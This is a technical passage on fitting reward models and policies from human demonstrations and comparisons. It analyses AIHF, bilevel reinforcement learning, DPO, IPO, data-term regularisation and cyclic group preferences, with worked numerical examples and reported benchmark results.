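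They argue that the joint policy is an average of the policies that each kind of data would give alone, and so has a lower variance. With two responses it is exactly an average, since 0.64 is 10/14 of 0.8 plus 4/14 of 0.25. With three responses it may not be. Suppose 100 demonstrations contain A 10 times, B 80 times and C 10 times, A and B each win 500 of the 1,000 comparisons between them, and C wins nine of its ten comparisons with B. The demonstrations alone give A 10%, and the comparisons alone give it 9%. Together they give it 39%, which is not an average of the two. The result is still sensible, because A does as well as B in many comparisons and C is rare in the demonstrations.

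The joint fit also depends on how much of each kind of data the developer collected. With 80 demonstrations of A and 20 of B, but the same four comparisons, A's probability rises to 0.78. With the original ten demonstrations and 400 comparisons, of which B won 300, it falls to 0.26. The sequential answer is 0.57 in all these cases because it depends only on the proportions within each kind of data.

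Whether 0.57 or 0.64 is the better answer depends on whether the demonstrations and the comparisons reflect the same scores. Li and colleagues assume that they do, with demonstrators choosing responses with probabilities set by the scores that govern the comparisons. If so, pooling the two kinds of data makes sense. In one of their examples, two equally good responses have 50 demonstrations each, and one wins six comparisons out of ten. The sequential policy gives that response 60% and the joint policy gives it 51%, while the correct figure is 50%. But people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written, and they may repeat a misconception that they would reject if they saw it beside a correction. In such cases the disagreement between the two kinds of data is informative, and averaging it away would lose what the comparisons were collected to provide.

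Another example in the paper has 50 possible responses and demonstrations of only the first 45. The fine-tuned model gives the other five zero probability, so the sequential policy also gives them zero, however well they do in comparisons. The joint policy gives them about the right probability. This advantage again depends on the uniform reference, because the joint policy would also give zero probability to any response that the reference model excludes.

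### The algorithm and its guarantee

Gradient ascent on an outer objective normally requires working out how the inner solution responds to a change in the scores. The general formula involves second derivatives of the inner objective, which are expensive for a large network. AIHF avoids them because the inner solution has an exact formula. Differentiating the log-probability of a demonstration with respect to the reward model's weights θ gives

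gradient of log π_r(y) = (1/β)·(gradient of r(y) − average gradient of r over responses from π_r)

Each update therefore raises the scores of demonstrations and lowers the scores of the policy's own responses. The two effects cancel on average once the policy matches the demonstrations. The lemma in the main text omits the factor 1/β that the appendix derives. A developer can absorb this factor into w, but the same w then means something different for each β.

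The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Improve the policy for the current scores, for example with proximal policy optimisation.
2. Draw a demonstration, a response from the improved policy and a human comparison.
3. Move θ by a small step along w times the gradient difference between the demonstration and the policy's response, plus the usual reward-modelling gradient for the comparison.

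The exact gradient needs responses from the best policy for the current scores, but the algorithm uses responses from its current policy. This works only if the current policy stays close to the best one as the scores change. In the two-response example with the 3 to 1 comparisons, suppose the policy stayed at 50–50. The demonstrations would then raise A's lead d at a constant rate of 10·(0.8 − 0.5) = 3, and the comparisons would contribute 1 − 4·σ(d). The total, 4·(1 − σ(d)), is always positive, so d would grow without limit. When the policy tracks the scores, the two contributions cancel at d = log(9/5) ≈ 0.59.

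Li and colleagues prove that with K iterations and step sizes proportional to 1/√K, two quantities shrink in proportion to 1/√K: the average gap between the policy's log-probabilities and those of the best policy, and the average squared gradient of the outer objective. They assume that the reward model's gradients are bounded and don't change too abruptly, and that under any policy the process settles quickly into a stable pattern of states. They also assume that the policy is updated by an exact formula rather than by training a neural network. The constants in the proof grow with the number of possible states, which for a language model are all the possible partial texts, so we can't tell from the theorem how many iterations a real model needs.

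A vanishing gradient means that training is approaching a stationary point, which may not be the best fit. Suppose the reward model has two weights, as in the citation example, and computes A's lead as d = u·v. At u = v = 0 both gradients are zero, so training that started there would never change the weights, and the policy would stay at 50–50 with an objective of −9.70. The best value is −9.12, at u·v = 0.59. If each response instead has its own freely adjustable score, the objective is concave and any stationary point is a global optimum.

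### Experiments with joint fitting

Li and colleagues first trained Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's public data set of helpful and harmless responses. The reward model had 1.4 billion parameters in every case. They used 10,000 of the preferred responses as demonstrations, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the results. AIHF ended up ahead of RLHF at all three sizes. These are the scores for the 1-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs:

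| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Doubling the comparisons helped RLHF much more than AIHF, and AIHF with 5,000 comparisons beat RLHF with 10,000. This is consistent with demonstrations making up for missing comparisons. AIHF also stayed closer to the fine-tuned model in KL divergence. However, the responses were judged by a reward model rather than by people. The demonstrations were also responses that had won comparisons, so the two kinds of data were unusually consistent about what counts as a good response.

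The demonstrations and comparisons agreed less in the simulated robot tasks, where the demonstrations came from a well-trained agent and the comparisons from weaker ones. On the Hopper task, the demonstrations had an average return of about 3,560, while the preferred and rejected behaviour in the comparisons averaged 3,025 and 2,345. AIHF outperformed RLHF on all three tasks, although it started from a random policy and RLHF started from one that already imitated the demonstrations. The demonstrations contained the best behaviour in the data, so a method that gives them more influence should do well on these tasks.

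The larger test used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons. Proximal policy optimisation didn't fit on the available hardware, so the researchers used DPO in the inner step instead. The policy generated several responses to each prompt, and DPO trained it on the ones the current reward model scored highest and lowest. On six public benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, AIHF averaged 64.75%, compared with 59.46% for the starting model and 63.19% for DPO. More than half of its lead over DPO came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

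The paper also lists an RLHF model at 61.68%, but this is Zephyr-7B-beta, which its developers trained with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter results therefore don't compare joint fitting with the standard pipeline. Two simplified variants of AIHF came close to the full method, at 64.29% and 64.50%. The first, DPO with a demonstration term, did best with the smallest demonstration weight tried, 0.0001.

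RewardBench is more informative about the scores because it compares reward models directly, checking whether they rank pairs of responses correctly. The jointly fitted model averaged 72.63%, and the one fitted to comparisons alone averaged 71.15%. The whole gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 69.22% to 76.75%. The joint model was about one point worse in both chat categories and nearly the same on safety.

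### Uniqueness when a network is the policy

The KL term guarantees a unique best policy only when the policy can be any distribution over responses. For example, the earlier model that chose two colour words independently had two best policies when the reward for matching words was 4 and β = 1. One nearly always answered "red red" and the other "blue blue".

Suppose the demonstrations contain "red red" eight times and "blue blue" twice. If the scores favour "red red" very slightly, the best policy gives the demonstrations a log-likelihood of about −16. If they favour "blue blue" just as slightly, the log-likelihood is about −62. The outer objective jumps where the two sequences score equally, so it has no gradient there.

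Three works from 2026 analyse nested problems with policies of this kind. The outer gradient, including the effect of the scores on the policy, is called a hypergradient. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) approximates it without second derivatives, using the same exponential form as AIHF. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the errors of the approximating networks, the number of samples needed to bring the average squared gradient down to ε grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ for the previous best method for continuous problems.

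The analysis requires the inner problem to satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which says that half the squared gradient norm is always at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the objective and its optimum. This rules out suboptimal stationary points but allows several equally good solutions. The analysis also assumes that the solution the algorithm follows is isolated, with a nonsingular matrix of second derivatives, so that it moves smoothly when the scores change.

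Ordinary networks violate the second assumption whenever some change in the weights leaves the policy unchanged, such as adding the same constant to every logit. The second derivative in that direction is zero, so the matrix is singular. One step of the proof also uses a growth condition that the paper defines only for functions with a unique minimum. The result is therefore most reliable where the solution is unique, at least in the region that training visits.

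The PL condition is questionable. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, construct a smooth policy that gives every action a positive probability but still has a stationary point that isn't optimal. They derive curvature near the reference model from a sufficiently strong KL penalty instead of assuming the PL condition. This curvature gives exactly one best policy within a certain distance of the reference, and they prove that training is very likely to stay within that distance. The number of samples needed again grows as 1/ε².

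In the colour example, a stronger penalty lowers the best policy's expected reward. When β is 2 or more, the restricted model's only best policy is the reference model itself, which gives matching words half the time. Its expected reward is 2, compared with about 3.8 for either of the best policies at β = 1. Gaur and colleagues also assume smooth, bounded rewards, finitely many actions, and a policy whose adjustable directions all have distinct effects at the start of training. A second network that estimates future rewards must be able to represent them with only a small error, which shrinks as the network's scale grows. Their guarantee covers the selected local solution, which may not be the best policy overall.

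Both papers also define the outer objective differently from AIHF. In both, people compare responses drawn from the current policy, so changing the scores changes which pairs people see, which can distort the scores. Suppose people prefer A to B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a true score lead of 2, and the policy has a uniform reference with β = 1. With a lead of 2, the policy gives the same answer twice in 79% of pairs, and no scores can predict the outcome of such a pair because it is random. The average loss is lowest when A's lead is about 1.1, because the policy then produces more pairs whose outcome is predictable. AIHF avoids this effect by using a fixed data set of comparisons.

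### Constraints in the inner problem

Adding a safety constraint to the inner problem brings in further conditions. Jiang, He and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nature of Regularity Assumptions in Bilevel Optimization*, examine three that earlier work commonly assumes:

- The gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent, so the multipliers are unique.
- Every binding constraint has a positive multiplier.
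- The objective, adjusted for the constraints, curves the right way in every direction that the constraints leave open.

They prove that requiring these conditions for every value of the outer variable is a strong assumption, because for some problems no small change to the objective or constraints can make the conditions hold everywhere. Requiring them for almost every value is a weak assumption. If the functions are smooth and the constraint set has some room to spare, small random changes make the conditions hold for almost every value with probability one.

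The cap on C from the previous section shows why the stronger requirement fails. Suppose A and B have scores of 0 and 1, β = 1, the reference probabilities are the usual ones, and C is capped at 30% of answers. As C's score rises from zero, its probability rises until it reaches 30% at a score of about 1.04, and then stays there. At the score where C first reaches 30%, the cap binds but its multiplier is zero. The best policy is unique at every score, but its response to the score has a kink there, and so does an outer objective that depends on the policy. A slightly different cap or reference model would move the kink, not remove it.

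An algorithm is unlikely to land exactly on such a point, but Jiang and colleagues show that the hypergradient formulas become numerically unreliable in a neighbourhood around it. If the other conditions fail, the multipliers can jump or a local solution can disappear.

Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, do not require the inner problem to have a unique solution. They fix a randomised training algorithm and define the outer objective as the expected loss of the policy it returns, which is a single number even if the inner problem has many solutions. One application they describe is fitting the reward and safety models of Safe RLHF while accounting for the constrained policy those models produce.

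To differentiate this average, the method replaces each reward with a random signal that has the same mean. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, for example, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 0.625 and −2 otherwise. The reward model then affects training only through known probabilities, so the method can estimate the gradient without tracing every update. It requires strict feasibility with the same minimum margin for every outer value, as well as bounded rewards and constraint signals that vary smoothly.

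Solving the nested problem takes many samples. If the inner and outer problems have the same target accuracy ε, the bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 256. The objective is also specific to one training algorithm, so changing the step size or the number of iterations changes the problem being solved, and possibly its best scores.

### Imitative generalisation

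Human judgement can also enter a fit to data as a prior. Paul Christiano proposed this in *Learning the prior* (2020), and Beth Barnes developed it in *Imitative Generalisation* (2021). The method searches for a hypothesis z, such as a written explanation of how to classify something, that solves

maximise over z: log Prior(z) + sum over the data of log P(y | x, z)

People judge how plausible the hypothesis z is, which gives the prior. They also predict the label y of each input x assuming z is true, which gives the likelihood. In practice, models would learn to imitate both kinds of judgement. People would then use the chosen hypothesis to label new inputs, and a model would train on those labels. The aim is for the system to generalise as informed people would, rather than in whatever way is easiest for a network to learn.

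Barnes gives the example of dog photographs in which all the huskies happen to stand on snow. A network might learn to recognise snow instead of huskies. A person would find it implausible that the ground determines a dog's breed, and would prefer a hypothesis about the dog's appearance.

If the labels are discrete, the prior probabilities add up to one, and some hypothesis has a positive score (prior times likelihood), then a best hypothesis exists, even among infinitely many. The likelihood can't exceed one, so a hypothesis can beat a score of 0.01 only if its prior is above 0.01, and fewer than a hundred hypotheses can have such a prior. If people instead rate plausibility on a scale without a fixed total, a search may keep finding higher ratings without reaching a best one. An optimiser could also find a hypothesis that only sounds plausible, much as a policy can find a string that a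 reward model overrates.

The best hypothesis may not be unique. Two wordings of the same explanation may tie, which is harmless because they give the same labels. A tie is a problem when the hypotheses agree on the existing data but disagree on new inputs, because the data and the prior then don't determine the new labels.

When two hypotheses are nearly tied, a small error in people's judgement can also switch which one is chosen, and this could change many of the new labels at once. Suppose the snow hypothesis gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.99 and the appearance hypothesis gives each 0.95. The labels are then about 62 times as likely under the snow hypothesis, so the appearance hypothesis is chosen only if people consider it more than about 62 times as plausible. With 200 such labels, the threshold would be about 3,800. Averaging the predictions of all hypotheses, weighted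 by prior times likelihood, would avoid both ties and sudden switches, but people would then have to work with many explanations instead of one.

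## Merging the two models into a single objective

Nested fitting still trains one network for the scores and another for the policy, and the policy must be updated as the scores change. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains only the policy, because the scores can be calculated from the policy that is optimal for them.

### From the best policy back to the scores

The formula π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z turns scores into a policy. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the score instead:

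r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z

Z is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to add up for a language model. But β·log Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the term cancels:

probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = σ(β·log(π*(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β·log(π*(y₂)/π₀(y₂)))

Replacing π* with the policy being trained and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO objective. The quantity β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is called the policy's implicit reward. In the running example with β = 1, the best policy (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) has implicit rewards of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the original scores 0, 1 and 2, each reduced by log Z = 1.03.

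If the policy can be any distribution that gives every response some probability, each set of scores has one best policy, and each policy is the best one for a set of scores that is unique up to a constant. DPO is therefore a Bradley-Terry fit with a free score for each response, written in different variables. The reference model and β determine which policy corresponds to the fitted scores, but don't affect the score differences or how well those differences fit the comparisons.

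Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one task, models wrote positive continuations of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved a higher reward than proximal policy optimisation (PPO) at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the true reward, so PPO must have fallen short of its own optimum. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. When people compared the two methods' Reddit summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

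### What the comparisons leave open

DPO is a Bradley-Terry fit, so it has no finite solution when Ford's condition fails. Suppose the only record for a prompt is that C beat A. The loss falls towards zero as the probability of A goes to zero, however the rest is divided between B and C. The policies (0, 0.3, 0.7) and (0, 0.999, 0.001) over (A, B, C) are therefore equally good limits. Raising β doesn't help, because any positive multiple of an infinite log-ratio is still infinite. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that with one labelled pair per prompt, as in some public data sets, the policies that minimise the loss don't depend on the reference model.

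Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) report in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that, in practice, DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinite size, which often produces a degenerate policy.

Responses that nobody compared cause a different problem. Suppose people compare only A and B, and B wins 73% of the time, as the scores 0 and 1 predict. With β = 1, DPO then requires B to be 1.63 times as probable as A, and nothing more. Both of these policies meet the requirement:

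| Policy (A, B, C) | Implied chance that people prefer B to A | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.304, 0.496, 0.200 | 0.73 | 0.582 | 0.10 |
| 0.004, 0.006, 0.990 | 0.73 | 0.582 | 1.54 |

These two policies both have the lowest possible loss, though the second almost always gives a response that no labeler has seen. The KL penalty that DPO started from would distinguish between them, but it affects the loss only through the ratios of compared responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this objection and adds that real data almost always contain too few comparisons to determine the policy.

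In ordinary RLHF, the reward model also scores C, so the best policy is unique. In DPO, the training process determines which policy results. If each response has its own logit, gradient descent from the reference model raises B's logit, lowers A's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged, which leads almost exactly to the first policy in the table. In a network with shared weights, C's probability can change a lot. In *C2-DPO*, Asadi et al. (2026) limit how much probability can move between the preferred and rejected responses, and report improvements over plain DPO on several language models. In the example, requiring A and B to keep their combined 80% would leave only the first policy.

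### Identity preference optimisation

Near-certain preferences cause trouble because Bradley-Terry scores measure preferences in log-odds, which have no upper limit. In 2023, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which works with the preference probability itself:

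maximise over π: E[probability that y beats y′] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀), with y drawn from π and y′ from a fixed policy μ

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as one of a family of objectives that apply an increasing function to the preference probability. IPO applies the identity function, hence the name. Applying the log-odds function instead gives the usual reward when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

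The reward in IPO is a response's win rate against μ, so the best policy is again π₀(y)·exp(win rate/β)/Z. If μ is the reference model, the win rates of A, B and C are 0.355, 0.569 and 0.760, and the best policy with β = 1 is (0.427, 0.317, 0.256). Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the odds between two responses can't change from their value under π₀ by more than a factor of e^(1/β), however one-sided the comparisons are.

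As with DPO, training needs no reward model. Let h be the difference between the two log-ratios, log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the loss as the average of

(h − 1/(2β))²

If one response beats another with probability p, the target for its log-ratio is 1/(2β) in a fraction p of the comparisons and −1/(2β) in the rest. The loss for the pair is lowest when the log-ratio equals the average of these targets, (p − 0.5)/β. DPO's loss is lowest when it equals log(p/(1 − p))/β.

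| Chance that the first response wins | β·h under DPO | β·h under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.50 |

The same β therefore has different effects in the two methods. When preferences are almost evenly split, DPO moves the policy about four times as far as IPO.

IPO minimises a sum of squares, which always has a minimum, so with finitely many responses it has a finite best fit even without upsets. The fit is unique if chains of comparisons connect all the responses. If C beat A in the only recorded comparison and β = 0.1, IPO raises the odds of C to A from 0.4 to about 59 and no further. B's probability is still undetermined, so IPO solves the problem of preferences that are certain but not that of missing comparisons.

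The limit on h also restricts how far IPO can correct a poor reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that even with zero loss, the rejected response stays more probable than the preferred one if the reference model favoured it by a factor of more than e^(1/(2β)). When β = 0.1, this factor is about 148, which is small for a ratio between the probabilities of two long texts.

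### When training limits the policy

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes that the policy can be any distribution. Suppose instead that a network can change the probability of C but must keep A and B in their reference ratio of 5 to 3. With the correct scores and β = 1, the best policy for RLHF gives C 56%. DPO has to explain every comparison through a single number, C's lead over A and B together, and its answer depends on which pairs people compared:

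| Method | Comparisons involving C | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with correct scores | any | 56% |
| DPO | with A only | 65% |
| DPO | with A and B equally often | 51% |
| DPO | with B only | 40% |

With an unrestricted policy and enough comparisons to connect all three responses, every entry would be 53%. The restricted network can't give A and B different implicit rewards, so DPO is fitting a reward model of the wrong form. The title of the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* describes this problem.

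Hu, He and Wipf prove that DPO and RLHF can reach different policies when the policy is constrained, including by early stopping, weight decay or limited network capacity. In their simulation with three responses, DPO and RLHF with the correct reward reached almost the same policy when trained without weight decay. When the same weight-decay penalty was added to both objectives, the policies moved apart, and the distance grew considerably as the penalty became stronger.

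Three of the same researchers took this further in a later paper, *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue there that DPO needs a justification that still holds when training is constrained, and they rederive its loss from a Gaussian estimation problem. The point matters most when every comparison between two responses favours the same one. The unrestricted loss then has no finite solution, so the resulting policy depends largely on early stopping or weight decay, and DPO's equivalence with RLHF can't explain why that policy is good.

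### Does the reference model have to be good?

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the reference model is good enough.

Let δ₀ be the reference model's log-odds of giving a preferred response over a dispreferred one, and let Δr be the preferred response's true score minus the dispreferred one's. The best RLHF policy has log-odds of δ₀ + Δr/β. If δ₀ is below −Δr/β, this sum is negative, so even the best policy gives the dispreferred response more often. Yang and colleagues argue that the derivation of DPO implicitly excludes such cases, and that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives in them.

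The algebra says otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preferred response wins a share σ(Δr) of the comparisons and loses the rest. With unlimited comparisons, a policy with log-odds δ has an average DPO loss on this pair of

−σ(Δr)·log σ(β·(δ − δ₀)) − σ(−Δr)·log σ(−β·(δ − δ₀))

This is smallest when β·(δ − δ₀) = Δr, or δ = δ₀ + Δr/β, exactly as in RLHF. The sign of the result doesn't matter.

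Suppose the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, with the usual scores and β = 1. Both methods then have the same best policy, (0.907, 0.025, 0.068). This policy may be bad, since it answers A 13 times as often as C although people prefer C to A 88% of the time. *FestDPO* (2026) states the equivalence under the Bradley-Terry model without any condition on the reference, and Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO holds whatever the sign of the log-odds.

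The theorem seems to depend on the reference model because the two halves of its proof assume different data. The half that shows agreement requires data in which each response in a pair is sometimes preferred, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The half that shows disagreement counts only the preferred response's wins, so raising that response's odds always lowers the loss. With such data, the loss has no finite minimum for a good reference model either, so what matters for the optimum is whether the labels go both ways.

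#### The part that concerns training

The size of DPO's update on a pair is proportional to σ(−β·(δ − δ₀)). This weight is one half at the start of training, whatever the reference model, and it shrinks as the policy moves towards the chosen response. If δ₀ = −47 and β = 0.1, the weight has fallen to 0.009 by the time the two responses are equally probable. Yang and colleagues are therefore right that training of ordinary length could stop while the rejected response is still more probable, even when the labels are one-sided. But the weight never reaches zero, so with such labels longer training would eventually make the chosen response more probable.

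On a standard preference data set, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1, the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs. The average of Δr/β was only 0.20, while δ₀ had a standard deviation of 46.69, so in practice the condition requires little more than that the reference model assign a higher probability to the chosen response. This is a poor test of quality for long texts. If each token lowers the log-probability by half a nat on average, an extra 100 tokens lower it by 50 nats, however good the response is.

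#### The constrained remedy

Yang and colleagues constrain RLHF so that the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. In the strict version, the log-odds of every labelled pair must be at least a margin m, so π(y⁺) ≥ e^m·π(y⁻). This constraint is linear in the probabilities, so the problem remains convex and has only one solution if any policy is feasible. If the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), requiring C to beat A by a margin of 0.1 changes them to (0.45, 0.05, 0.50). The constraint is meant to change the objective, and it enforces a mislabelled pair as strictly as a correct one.

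The softer version, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds γ times the average log-odds of the labelled pairs to the RLHF objective. With finitely many responses, this objective has no maximum if some response loses more often than it wins. As that response's probability goes to zero, the bonus grows without limit, while the reward and the KL penalty stay finite. The loss used for training is a different problem. It is the DPO loss with an extra margin that the policy must exceed:

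−log σ(β·(δ − δ₀) − γ·(1/π₀(y⁺) + 1/π₀(y⁻)))

The margin depends only on the reference model, so it stays fixed during training. But for a response with a log-probability of −300, 1/π₀ is about 10^130, so the weight of γ = 0.25 in the experiments makes sense only if the probabilities are rescaled, for example per token.

The experiments tested only this softer version, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO had a length-controlled win rate of 26.57%, compared with 25.09% for DPO and 20.41% for IPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, the win rates were 32.6% for CPO, 28.9% for DPO and 26.9% for IPO.

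The differences were larger when Yang and colleagues spoiled the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from part of the data. They then trained on the remaining comparisons, with these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Share of data used to spoil the reference | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.23% | 27.60% |
| 30% | 15.48% | 27.35% |
| 40% | 15.98% | 24.34% |

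This is good evidence that a margin helps when the reference model is poor, but not that DPO and RLHF have different optima, since the best RLHF policy would inherit the same faults from the reference model. A smaller β would also reduce the reference model's influence, so it is the obvious alternative to compare with a margin.

### Adding a data loss

Adding a term for the data to the objective is another way to settle what the comparisons leave open. InstructGPT's training used a similar term in 2022, mixing the text-prediction objective into reinforcement learning. The KL penalty had already made the best policy unique. If a policy could set its probabilities in each context independently, the added term would not change the best answer to a user's prompt, because a passage of web text is a different context. The term helped because the model uses the same weights for both contexts.

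DPO has no separate KL penalty, so a data term on the same prompts can do more:

maximise over π: E_P[log σ(β·h)] + α·E_d[log π(y)]

Here d is the distribution of responses in the data and α is the weight on the data term. If each response has its own logit, the objective is concave. Raising the logit of a response that nobody compared changes only the data term, at a rate of α·(d(y) − π(y)). At the optimum this rate is zero, so the model's probability for every uncompared response equals its frequency in the data.

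The table gives the best policies when the data frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as in the reference model, and β = 1.

| α | A and B compared, B wins 73% | One comparison, C beats A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.397, 0.403, 0.200 | 0.285, 0.300, 0.415 |
| 0.1 | 0.321, 0.479, 0.200 | 0.070, 0.300, 0.630 |
| → 0 | 0.304, 0.496, 0.200 | 0, 0.300, 0.700 |

Each row with a positive α gives the only solution for that α, even though DPO alone has infinitely many solutions in the first case and no finite solution in the second. As α goes to zero, the sum's solution approaches the DPO solution that makes the data most probable.

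If every possible response appears in the data, there is always a unique solution, whatever the comparisons, and it gives every response some probability. Real demonstrations cover very few of the possible responses. If the data for a prompt consist of a single chosen response, the best unrestricted policy gives that response every time, which is unique but useless. There may also be no solution. If the data contain only B and the only comparison is that C beat A, the data term pushes the probabilities of A and C towards zero while the preference term pushes the ratio of C's probability to A's towards infinity, and no policy achieves both.

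Hu, He and Wipf avoid this by drawing the data from the reference model, so that the data covers everything that model could write. Their objective, TYPO, also drops the reference model from the preference term and uses log π(y) as the score. When α is small, the policy samples responses with probability proportional to exp(r), rather than always giving the best one. In a simulation with target probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a weight of 0.00001, TYPO came close to the target, while DPO and IPO converged to always giving the first response.

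Which of these outcomes is better depends partly on the aim. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that a broad family of losses, including DPO and IPO, cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without also moving it away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. For example, suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which are already proportional to exp(r). DPO with β = 1 changes them to 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, as would RLHF. This change is a fault if the policy should reflect the spread of human preferences, but an improvement if the aim is higher reward.

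#### The data term as caution

The data term can also be derived from pessimism about the scores. Suppose an adversary chooses the scores after seeing the policy, and wants the policy to look as bad as possible compared with a baseline d. The adversary pays a price, with weight η, for scores that explain the human comparisons badly. The cautious policy solves

maximise over π, minimise over r: E_π[r] − E_d[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀) + η·L(r)

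where L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss. The expression is concave in the policy and convex in the scores, so with finitely many responses the order of the two steps can be swapped without changing the value. For fixed scores, the best policy is the exponential formula, which leaves β·log Z − E_d[r] + η·L(r) to minimise. Replacing r with β·log(π/π₀) + β·log Z turns this into

η·(DPO loss) − β·E_d[log π(y)] + a constant

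This objective is DPO plus a data term with weight α = β/η. The data term is therefore an adversarial regulariser, and a larger α means less trust in the comparisons.

The derivation also shows why uncompared responses get exactly their data frequency. The adversary can give such a response any score without penalty. It makes the score very low if the policy gives the response more often than the baseline does, and very high if the policy gives it less often, so the policy is safe only if it matches the baseline. A meaningless string that appears in no comparisons therefore becomes no more likely than it is under the baseline, whereas an ordinary reward model might happen to score it highly. This protection depends on the quality of the baseline, and it is weaker for a string that labelers have compared and overrated.

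### Training in turn or at once

Training on comparisons usually comes last. If it runs until it reaches an optimum of the DPO loss, the demonstrations can influence the result only through the reference model and the starting point. Reversing the order is worse, because a policy trained to the maximum-likelihood optimum on the demonstrations retains nothing from the comparisons.

For the case in which people compared only A and B, with α = 1, the results are:

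| Training | Policy | Data loss | DPO loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons last | 0.304, 0.496, 0.200 | 1.128 | 0.582 | 1.710 |
| Demonstrations last | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 1.030 | 0.693 | 1.723 |
| Both at once | 0.397, 0.403, 0.200 | 1.056 | 0.606 | 1.662 |

Training on demonstrations and preferences together minimises the sum of the two losses, so it must have the lowest sum. The sum is the right measure only if the developer wants to balance the two losses this way. If the reference model was fine-tuned on the demonstrations, they also count twice, as they did in the joint fit.

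The result of alternating between the losses depends on how long each phase lasts. If the developer switches after every small step, the policy stays close to the joint solution. If each phase runs to convergence, the policy swings between the policies in the first two rows without settling, and ends as whichever one the last phase produced.

The best weight on the demonstrations may be very small, as it was in Li and colleagues' experiments on joint fitting. At such a weight, the demonstrations barely change the odds between responses that people have compared many times with mixed results. In distribution space, however, they still determine the probability of every response that nobody compared.

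## When preferences cannot be expressed as a score

Reward models and DPO both assume that score differences determine how often people prefer one response to another. A group can have preferences that no set of scores can describe, even if every member ranks the responses consistently.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

Suppose three people rank the three responses. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match these majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to show that averaging over people can produce cyclic preferences even when no individual's preferences are cyclic.

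A Bradley-Terry model can be fitted to such data without revealing a problem. If people compare each pair equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons overall. The best fit is therefore unique up to a constant and gives all three responses the same score, as in the earlier cycle with one win each. The fitted model predicts that each response in a pair has a 50% chance of winning, though the true majorities are two to one. With equal rewards, the solution to the KL-penalised problem is the reference model for every β, just as it would be if nobody had any preference. Collecting more comparisons would only make the equal scores more certain.

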